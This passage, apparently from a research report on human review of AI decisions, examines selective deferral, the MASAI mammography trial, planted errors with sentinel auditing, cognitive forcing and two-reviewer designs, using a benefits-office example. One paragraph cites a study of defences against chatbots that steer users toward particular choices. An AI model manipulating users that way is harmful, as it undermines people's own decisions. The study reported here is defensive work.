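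### Did the fact-checkers stop trying?

The underload objection and the economic argument about effort both suggest that people would do worst when the AI is most confident, because they stop checking. The fact-checkers did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true.

Seeing the AI's estimate did surprisingly little harm to the quality of people's own information, which Agarwal and colleagues estimated separately from what the AI told them. For statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, seeing its estimate lowered the chance that people's own information pointed to the right answer by 2.7 percentage points. For the other statements, the effect was close to zero.

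People lost more accuracy by trusting their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if they had weighted their own information correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they had weighted the AI's correctly. In this experiment, then, the main reason to keep people away from cases where the AI was confident was that they overrode its correct answers, and lapses in effort mattered less.

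These were amateurs, and professionals may err differently. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier research found the reverse in radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI but did not overrate their own information.

### What a better AI leaves for people

GPT-4o is an old model, and it had no web access in the experiment. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues ask what would change with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly with web search. They combined Sol's estimates for 5,000 statements with the V(x) they had measured in 2024, without running a new experiment.

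| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI passes on uncertain statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements passed on | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. On most of those statements, they would be barely better than the AI. Requiring people to decide every statement would lower accuracy by about 3.4 points compared with Sol alone, even if they saw Sol's estimates.

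This forecast assumes that people would respond to a 95% estimate from Sol just as they did to one from GPT-4o. The database's official answers are also unreliable at this level of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues rechecked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Even so, the forecast suggests that selective deferral doesn't guarantee reviewers a useful role, because a better AI may also leave them less to add to each case they get.

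### Mammograms with one reader or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden was a much larger test, with professional radiologists as the reviewers. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

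*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover almost 106,000 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That range excludes a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

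Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, statistically significantly more than the 73.8% caught without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups. According to the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

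Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows that the AI distributed the cancers unevenly.

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | one |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | one |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | two |

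Without AI, the radiologists found one cancer in about 200 examinations, which is also how often the benefits office's AI is wrong. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that pace, she would read images scored 1 to 7 for about 100 hours to find one cancer. Few professional tasks seem to fit the underload objection better.

Radiologists saw the score of every examination, and the trial's designers expected and wanted the scores to influence them. Lång and colleagues hoped that radiologists would become less willing to call back women with low scores, reducing false alarms, and more willing to call back women with high scores, reducing missed cancers. The design deliberately uses the same shift in criterion that makes people miss rare targets.

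The shift makes sense as long as the score is a good guide. But if the AI gives a cancer a low score, the score also makes the radiologist less likely to object, so her reading is not an independent check on the AI's worst mistakes. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the scores did not bias radiologists harmfully, but that rate doesn't measure missed cancers. Interval cancers are better evidence, and they did not become significantly more common. But the overall figure combines all scores, so extra misses among low-risk images could be offset by fewer misses among high-risk ones.

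The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the images, because the AI marked suspicious spots on examinations with scores of 8 to 10, and those marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers. All the reading took place at one centre, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI.

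### What if nobody reads the low-risk images?

MASAI reduced the number of readings without letting the AI report any image alone. The next step would be for the AI to clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist, much as the benefits AI decides 9,500 claims without a reviewer.

The figures from Lång and colleagues suggest that if nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found, or about 2.5%. They might have used the roughly 600 hours saved to find more than six other cancers, for example by giving more women a second reader, but the trial did not test this.

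Radiologists also have information that the AI lacks. Of the 440 women they called back despite scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A clinic that let the AI clear images alone would need another way to make sure a person assessed women with symptoms.

Much of the evidence for leaving images to the AI comes from simulations on old mammograms. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a Swedish simulation, using images from more than 7,000 women, in which the AI's scores could have spared radiologists more than half of their screening workload. Researchers can use such a simulation to count the cancers among the images that nobody would have read, but not to test whether radiologists would read the remaining images differently once the AI had removed most of the normal ones. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did change their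 decisions when they knew that an AI had deferred.

A clinic could go further and have radiologists read only the images with the top score. In Norwegian screening data reported in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an older version of the AI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. This suggests that, even with the newer version, radiologists would not read the images for about one in 15 of the cancers they now find.

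Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Not all of the rest should count as AI misses, because the radiologists had not detected them either and many may not have been visible yet. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Still, although the newer version agreed more often with radiologists' findings, it was no better than the old one at flagging the cancers they miss.

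Lång and colleagues favour keeping the final decision with a radiologist, partly because the legal position of an AI that reads alone is uncertain.

### Does deferral cure underload?

Deferral eliminates underload only if the AI decides the easy cases alone. If the law requires a person to read every case, sorting just concentrates the dull work in one pile, where targets are even rarer than before. In MASAI, one examination in 14 on the double-reading list contained a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about one in 1,000 on the single-reading list.

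When the AI passes on only uncertain cases, nearly every file the reviewer sees is doubtful. This could wear her out, but there is little sign of it so far. The clinicians found cases slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions, rating their difficulty 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI. Pesenti and colleagues found no decline in accuracy as people classified 150 deferred images. They also cite research by Hemmer and colleagues in which people were more satisfied, and felt more capable, when they worked on deferred items than on random ones. But these were short sessions, and nobody in them had spent months reviewing only doubtful cases.

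There is better evidence that the mix of deferred cases can bias reviewers. Pesenti and colleagues first tested three deferral methods and found that they pass on a disproportionate share of whichever kind of case was rare in the AI's training data. In a set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed on about 10% of the images, these included between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This helps against underload, because the doctor sees the rare condition more often. But the rare kind can also end up making up most of the deferred cases. When the researchers removed most images of one type of galaxy from another AI's training data, that type rose from about half of the deferred images to about 90% with two of the methods.

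Next, 226 people classified deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, without being told whether their answers were right. Half the images were smooth for some participants, 90% for others, and 10% for the rest.

| Share of smooth images | Smooth images classified correctly | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |

People did worst on the common type of image, whichever type that was. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. Overall accuracy was lower in the two lopsided groups because most of their images were the type people misjudged more often.

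Pesenti and colleagues think the reason may be the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row, for example, starts to doubt that the next answer can be "B" too. In the lopsided groups, the longer people had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers don't regard it as conclusive. The result also resembles Levari and colleagues' finding that people without feedback widen a category as its members become rarer.

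A benefits reviewer could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 40 of the 500 deferred claims, or 8%, were wrongly decided. If she assumes that about half of the AI's doubtful decisions are wrong, a long run of correct ones may make her suspicious and lead her to change decisions that are right. In the experiment, the odds of misjudging a smooth image were about 2.2 times as high when 90% of the images were smooth as when half were. If the reviewer's odds of changing a right decision rose as much, f would rise from 2% to about 4.3%. She would spoil about 20 right decisions instead of nine, and the number of wrong decisions left after her review would rise from 27 to about 38 in 10,000. Judging galaxies is very different from judging claims, so these numbers only illustrate the risk.

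Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. The office could also tell the reviewer that about one deferred decision in 12 is wrong. They did not test whether this helps, but it takes almost no effort.

Deferral also means the reviewer no longer sees ordinary claims, which might help her judge the odd ones. If she sees only contradictory tenancy papers, she could forget how often honest claimants submit untidy paperwork. None of these experiments tested for this effect, since it would probably take weeks or months to develop.

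Passing on only uncertain cases also means that the reviewer never sees the AI's confident errors. In the MASAI analysis, the AI scored 36 of the 244 cancers below 10, and radiologists found them only because they still read those images.

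## Can planted errors keep reviewers checking?

Planted errors can probably help reviewers catch more errors, at least of the kinds that someone thought to plant. A planted error is an item known to be wrong that an office adds to a reviewer's work to test or sustain her checking. It makes errors more common among the items she checks without making the AI worse, so it could help where the law requires a person to read every case. Many airports already use the method, but there is little public evidence that it helps them find real weapons. The main argument for using it in AI review rests on a payment scheme that works in theory and in simulations.

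### Fictitious weapons in real bags

At these airports, software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of randomly selected passenger bags, matching each threat's colour and brightness to the bag's contents. Many countries require this practice, which is called threat image projection (TIP). A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fake.

TIP measures the hit rate, the share of fictitious threats that a screener reports. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at a European airport. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before screening bags again. The hit rate ignores false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%, although the resulting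 queue would make this obvious.

Riz à Porta and colleagues think the 88% hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find, because many planted threats look unrealistic, which generally makes them easier to spot. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's TIP images, and on average the screeners judged about 34% of such images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was in a bag. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher hit rates also do better in a certification test.

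### Do screeners find more real threats?

Real threats are so rare that airports can hardly count the ones their screeners miss, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that performance data from TIP are classified. It cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because airports that adopt TIP may improve their training or equipment at the same time.

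In the laboratory, researchers can count misses of both planted and ordinary targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues did this in 2007 with people who searched X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. Weapons were rare, and the searchers usually weren't told whether they were right. Halfway through, they saw a short burst of images, half of which contained a weapon, and got feedback after each one. They then missed fewer of the rare weapons in the ordinary images. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) cites such bursts as a way to reduce the prevalence effect, the rise in misses when targets are rare.

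According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts were the only one of seven remedies that raised detection of rare targets, but they also raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues explain that people used the burst to estimate how common targets were, and so needed less evidence to report one afterwards.

The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* came closer to TIP by scattering the planted targets through the session. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and one in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. It made no clear difference whether the extra displays came in a burst, with a T in half of them, or one at a time, with a T in every one. In a later experiment with two rare targets, T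 and O, scattering the planted targets raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant rise in false alarms.

But planting helped only with the kind of target that was planted. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking may explain this, as it showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often and did not examine more shapes before giving up. Students also improved without feedback, but only on the letter planted more often.

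If the benefits office plants misread tenancy agreements, the reviewer will probably get better at spotting them. She may still miss that the AI is using last year's housing allowance, and the office can't plant that error until somebody has thought of it.

In a less favourable result, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, known cases that test whether the reader is checking, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison, because a second reader roughly doubles the work. Planting errors in 2% of the files adds only about 2% more work, so it might be worthwhile even if a second reader would catch more.

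### Paying for planted errors

In the earlier bonus calculation, the office had to pay €125 for each right outcome to make checking worthwhile, because the AI was wrong only 0.5% of the time. If the office plants errors in 2% of the 200 files the reviewer reads each day, she gets about four planted errors and one real one. About 2.5% of her files are then wrong, and the bonus she needs falls to €0.50 / (0.025 × 0.8), or €25.

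Yin and colleagues propose an arrangement they call sentinel auditing. In a fixed share of tasks, chosen at random, the employer knows the right answer and makes the AI give a wrong one. The reviewer receives a bonus for each of these tasks she gets right, and for no others. Yin and colleagues assume that she knows the size of the bonus and how common planted errors are, but can't tell which tasks contain them.

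Let s be the share of files with a planted error and b the bonus for correcting one. As before, h is her chance of correcting an error when she checks, and c is the cost of her effort. Checking pays if

b ≥ c / (s × h)

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula. With s = 2%, the bonus is €31.25 whether the AI is wrong once in 200 decisions or once in 2,000. Among 10,000 files, the reviewer corrects 160 of the 200 planted errors and earns €5,000, which just covers her effort. Paying for right outcomes would cost about €1.25 million at the first error rate and €12.5 million at the second. The cost of sentinel auditing doesn't grow as the AI improves, because the office decides how often the reviewer sees an error she is paid to catch.

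Yin and colleagues prove this for a reviewer who can also choose how hard to check. If a is her effort, she chooses the level at which

s × u(b) × h′(a) = c′(a)

Here u(b) is how much she values the bonus, h′(a) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error, and c′(a) is how burdensome she finds that extra effort. None of these depends on the AI's accuracy.

Ordinary test questions would not have this effect, because the AI's answer has to be wrong on the planted items. Companies that pay people to label data often include questions with known answers, but a worker who copies the AI passes if the AI gets those questions right.

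The office could also pay a bounty for each real error the reviewer corrects, without planting any. It would have to recheck only the decisions she changed, and 40 bounties of €125 again come to €5,000. Yin and colleagues' proof that payments become unaffordable doesn't rule this out, because it covers only payments based on whether the final answers are right. But as the AI improves, the bounties become rarer and larger. At an error rate of 0.05%, she would receive about four payments of €1,250 in 50 working days, and by chance she could receive only one or two. Planting errors gives her many small payments instead, and shows the office how many of the planted errors she misses.

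### Could the reviewer beat the system?

In the model of Yin and colleagues, the reviewer changes an answer only after finding an error. But if every decision is either a grant or a refusal, a real reviewer could reverse them all without reading them. She would get all 200 planted cases right, collect €6,250, and make 9,950 correct decisions wrong. The office therefore has to recheck some of her reversals and penalise needless ones.

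She could also learn to recognise the planted files. Yin and colleagues show that if she always can, she has no financial reason to check the others. If she only suspects which files are planted, the bonus must be larger. For example, if she thinks an ordinary file has a 1.6% chance of being planted rather than 2%, the bonus she needs rises from €31.25 to about €39.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes the AI made in the past, since these look natural, but a reliable AI makes few mistakes. If review uncovered 40 in the last 10,000 claims, the office would have to use each one five times to plant 200, and the reviewer might start to recognise the repeated claims. The office can instead create as many errors as it needs by altering correct answers. But a careful reviewer might reasonably accept a payment that is €2 off, while one that is €2,000 off may be obvious at a glance. An artificial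 error can still serve its purpose if she has to read the documents to find it.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated workers. In one test, the workers responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected, and the scheme still beat the alternatives. This suggests that the scheme tolerates some misjudgement of people's motives, but it does not show how real caseworkers would behave. The EduPanel researchers planted errors in AI ratings and gave the ratings to real experts, but they were measuring how well the experts detected errors, not whether planting errors improves detection.

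Researchers could test whether planted errors help by giving two groups of caseworkers the same AI decisions, planting errors in only one group's files, and counting the real errors each group misses. If planting raised detection from 40% to 60%, each group would need to see about 95 real errors for the test to have a good chance of showing the improvement. At an error rate of 0.5%, each group would have to review 19,000 files, which would take ten reviewers about two weeks.

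### More errors caught, more right decisions spoiled

Planting errors may also make the reviewer object too readily. On the bell-curve model, a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 catches two or three of the 50 real errors and hardly ever objects to a right decision. If planting raises the error rate she sees to 2.5% and she adjusts her criterion to match, she catches about ten of the 50 but objects to about 23 right decisions. If every objection changes the decision, about 63 decisions end up wrong, compared with about 49 without planting.

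Her new criterion would be best if missing an error were about five times as bad as objecting to a right decision. That may well be true in a benefits office, especially if a colleague looks at each objection before it takes effect. Planting errors could also reduce wrong decisions if she had stopped opening the files, because she would start reading the evidence again.

The experiments with letters found no increase in false alarms, but a T is easy to tell from an L, and the students hardly ever raised false alarms at all. Judging a disputed tenancy is probably more like searching cluttered luggage, where Wolfe's bursts did increase false alarms.

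Some researchers have instead falsely told searchers that they missed targets. Caruso and colleagues cite one experiment in which this improved detection. They cite another, with mammograms, in which exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to see cancer. An employer who did this would be lying to staff about their work, which planting errors doesn't require.

### Sampling the AI's confident decisions

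Planted errors show how many errors the reviewer catches, but not how many the AI makes. To estimate the AI's errors, the office needs people to decide a random sample of claims from scratch. The sample should include decisions the AI makes with high confidence, because under selective deferral nobody else would check them.

If a share p of the decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no error is

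(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample falls below 5% when the sample reaches 598 decisions. If the office checks about 600 decisions and finds no errors, it can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the decisions are wrong. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 950 decisions to make the same claim. To claim an error rate below 0.05%, it needs to check about 6,000 and find no errors.

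A good AI can easily fail such a test. If it gets only 0.1% of claims wrong, about 45% of 600-claim samples will contain at least one error. The people who decide the claims afresh also make mistakes. If they get 1% wrong, they will disagree with a perfect AI on about six claims in 600, so the office has to investigate each disagreement before blaming the AI.

Regular samples can also reveal that the AI has become less reliable. Suppose the housing allowance changes, nobody updates the AI, and it starts to get 3% of claims wrong. If the office samples 25 claims a week, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error within four weeks. In those four weeks, at 200 claims a day, the AI will have made about 120 wrong decisions. The office can stop the system and correct them, but some claimants will already have gone without money they were owed.

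Sampling rarely catches any particular error. In the deferral example, ten errors are left among the 9,500 claims, and a sample of 600 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose using samples to keep people in practice as well. They describe an AI that sorts cybersecurity alerts on a submarine, where the operator has too many alerts rather than too few. The system would log every alert it handled alone for later audit and regularly make the operator review some of them. She would review more in calm periods and less in emergencies. They have not yet tested this.

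With both methods, the office can estimate how many errors survive review. If sampling suggests that the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, she should miss about ten real errors in 10,000 decisions. With 200 planted errors, the 80% figure is accurate to within about six percentage points. But the estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Any regulator who wants to use planted errors as a test faces the same problem.

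### When a fictitious decision takes effect

Planting errors in 2% of the files adds only about one day of reading to every 50, plus the time to prepare them. The bigger problem is that a planted decision could take effect. A fictitious gun exists only on the screener's display, but if the benefits reviewer approves a planted refusal and the letter goes out, a real person could lose money.

Suppose planting errors raises a reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 80%, so that she corrects 20 more of the 50 real errors. She still misses 40 of the 200 planted ones. If half of those took effect on real claims, they would cancel the gain. The office should therefore plant copies of closed claims with changed names, and the payment software must block payment on these copies without marking them on the reviewer's screen.

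Reviewers may also resent being tested, especially if their pay or job depends on the result. But airport screeners in Catchpole and colleagues' research said that TIP made their work more engaging. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect that screeners would see their hit rates as more valid feedback if fewer of the TIP images looked unrealistic.

Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer made to fail more often to keep them alert. Planted errors could have the same effect, because about four of every five errors in the reviewer's files would be planted. If nobody told her this, she might conclude that the AI was wrong 2.5% of the time. Under Yin and colleagues' scheme, she knows how common planted errors are. The office could also tell her after each file whether it contained a planted error, as airports do when a screener finds a fictitious gun.

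## Can the review task be arranged so that reviewers think for themselves?

Selective deferral and planted errors change which files reach the reviewer. An office can also change the review itself, by having her judge each claim before she sees the AI's answer, giving the same claim to two people, or taking the AI away for part of the day. Some of these arrangements make people less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. It is much less clear that they reduce wrong decisions when the AI is nearly always right, because most of the experiments used systems that were wrong at least one time in ten.

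### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cognitive forcing is meant to counter this effect. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, pauses and other measures that make doctors stop and reason when making a decision.

In the benefits office, the reviewer might have to enter "grant" or "refuse" before the software shows her the AI's decision. This ought to help against underload, since she then has to give an answer for every file. But she could still answer without reading the file. If 8,500 of the 10,000 decisions are grants, she can enter "grant" every time and agree with the AI on 85% of them.

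*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. In its experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

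| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of meals that people got right when the AI was wrong, but people did much better on those meals with no AI at all. The designs did not differ significantly, so making people decide first had no clear advantage over making them wait.

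Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since people gained 19 percentage points on the meals where the AI was wrong, they must have lost accuracy on the meals where it was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives a loss of about five points, from 72% to 67%. This smaller loss cancelled the gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

In the benefits office, the AI gets 199 of every 200 decisions right. If judging each case before seeing the AI's decision raised the reviewer's detection rate by 19 percentage points, she would correct nine or ten more of the 50 errors. But she would cancel that gain if she also wrongly overturned one more of every thousand correct decisions.

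Forcing also uses up reviewers' time and goodwill. Waiting thirty seconds on each of 200 files adds 100 minutes to the day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance.

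### Physicians and a failing AI

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, where the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, the physicians still did not reliably override the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

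One group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. By Neely's account this did not improve performance, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. If the two groups were the same size, each had only 24 physicians, so chance may explain much of that gap. It is also hard to see why forming a view first would make anyone worse at noticing that the AI is wrong.

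The failure was far more abrupt than most failures in practice, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. Even so, the error rate rose from 10% to 100% and most physicians didn't remark on it, which counts against the view that people miss errors mainly because errors are rare. A benefits reviewer who suddenly received a day's files with half the decisions wrong might not notice either, and would then have no reason to check more carefully.

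Evidence about outcomes does not always help people notice an AI's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups, but the physicians went on trusting the labels. In a second experiment the treatment worked for no one, and the physicians failed to realise this too.

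Requiring reviewers to write something down may not make them think for themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defences against chatbots that steer users towards particular choices. Without any defence, participants followed the chatbot's recommendation 71.7% of the time. A well-timed warning lowered this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the recommendation 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning. The experiment does not support the idea that more effort improves judgement, but with 150 participants spread over five groups, it could easily have missed a modest benefit of writing. Resisting a manipulative chatbot is also a different task from checking a claim.

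### Showing the evidence without an answer

The office could go further and never show the reviewer the AI's answer. The AI would point her to the relevant payslips and flag contradictions and points where its confidence is low, and she would decide. Benk and Miller included such a version in their word-puzzle experiment. People who received recommendations accepted weaker evidence as the session went on. Those who received only evidence held a steady standard, roughly the same as that of people with no AI.

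They were no more accurate overall, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got a plain recommendation. If the benefits reviewer slowed down in the same proportion, each file would take her about four minutes instead of 2.4, and the 10,000 claims would take 84 working days instead of 50. The extra time is hard to justify if the aim is fewer wrong decisions, but it might be justified where a steady standard matters in itself, for example so that claimants get the same treatment in the morning as in the afternoon.

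### Combining independent answers by a rule

All the designs discussed so far leave the reviewer to settle any conflict between her own view and the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) instead propose, in *Beyond AI advice*, that a person and an AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. Their decision stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice by recombining people's answers from ten existing data sets on tasks such as spotting skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. The procedure was more accurate in all ten data sets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

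The gain came from accepting the AI's answers more often, right or wrong, in a setting where the AI was right in 77% of cases. It did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker backed that answer only 47% of the time.

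For the benefits office, the comparison that matters is with the AI alone. Let q be the share of claims a caseworker gets wrong when she decides from scratch, and e the AI's error rate. If there are only two possible answers and everyone's mistakes are independent, the share of wrong decisions is

e × q + e × (1 − q) × q + (1 − e) × q²

The first term covers claims that both the AI and the caseworker get wrong. In the second, the caseworker is right but the tie-breaker agrees with the AI's wrong answer. In the third, the AI is right but the caseworker and the tie-breaker are both wrong and outvote it.

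| Caseworkers right on their own | Claims that need a tie-breaker | Wrong decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,040 | about 109 |
| 95% | about 545 | about 30 |
| 98% | about 250 | about 6 |

The AI alone makes 50 wrong decisions, so the procedure helps only if caseworkers are right more than about 93.4% of the time. Even two people who are each ten times as error-prone as the AI can therefore improve on it. But this calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. If caseworkers are right 95% of the time, the first one gets about 500 claims wrong. If the same untidy paperwork misleads the tie-breaker in 20% of those claims instead of 5%, they wrongly overrule the AI about 100 times instead of 25.

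The design is still attractive as an answer to underload. The first caseworker decides claims rather than looking for the AI's errors, so the rarity of those errors doesn't affect her. The tie-breaker sees only disputed claims, and in the 95% example the AI is wrong in about 9% of them. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tie-breaking role to the most experienced staff, whose time is expensive.

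The drawback is that a person must still decide all 10,000 claims, just as they would without the AI. Tie-breakers add to this work. In the ten data sets, they had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, though an AI and caseworkers who are nearly always right would disagree much less often.

### Two reviewers on the same file

The AI Act's two-person rule for facial matches relies on a second person as a safeguard, but a second reviewer can add little if each relaxes because the other is there. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of the errors, independently of the other. Each misses 40%, so 16% of the errors get past both, or eight of the benefits office's 50. If each relaxes and catches only 40%, then 36% get past both, almost as many as the 40% that one careful reviewer would miss.

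Two reviewers probably don't miss errors independently either. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each reviewer catches 60% overall, but together they miss 25% of the errors, rather than the 16% expected if their misses were independent, because both tend to miss the hard ones.

The office must also decide what happens when only one of the two reviewers objects. The table assumes that each reviewer works independently, catches 60% of the errors and objects to 0.2% of the correct decisions.

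| | Errors missed | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | about 20 | about 40 |
| Two reviewers, either can change a decision | 8 | about 40 | about 48 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree on a change | 32 | almost none | about 32 |

If either of two reviewers can change a decision, they catch the most errors but leave more wrong decisions than a single reviewer would, because they also overturn more correct ones. Requiring both to agree on a change leaves the fewest wrong decisions, even though it lets nearly two-thirds of the errors through. This ranking would change if a missed error did much more harm than a needless override.

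Social loafing is when people make less effort in a team than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this happens when the partner is a machine. Participants searched circuit boards for manufacturing defects, either alone or after a fairly reliable robot had inspected the boards. On average, people who followed the robot found 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people who worked alone found 4.2 of the same five.

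Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working with the robot looked at everything but took less of it in. If they are right, an office could not detect loafing from its logs, because the reviewer would still open every document and spend a normal amount of time on it. The experiment is a fair model of ordinary AI review, in which a person checks the work of a machine that is usually right.

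The drop from 4.2 to 3.3 is smaller than the one in the example above. If the second reviewer's detection rate fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, and the first reviewer's stayed at 60%, the pair would miss about 21% of the errors, compared with 40% for one reviewer working alone.

How much people loaf seems to depend on how good they think their partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier research did not find loafing behind a moderately reliable partner, and that people may even try harder behind a poor one. It also predicts that the first reviewer will keep working, because the second can see what the first missed, and that the second will ease off as she comes to trust the first. On this reasoning, an office that wants two real checks should hide the first reviewer's conclusions from the second.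 It should also measure each reviewer's detection rate separately, for instance with planted errors, so that neither can loaf unnoticed.

### Periods without the AI

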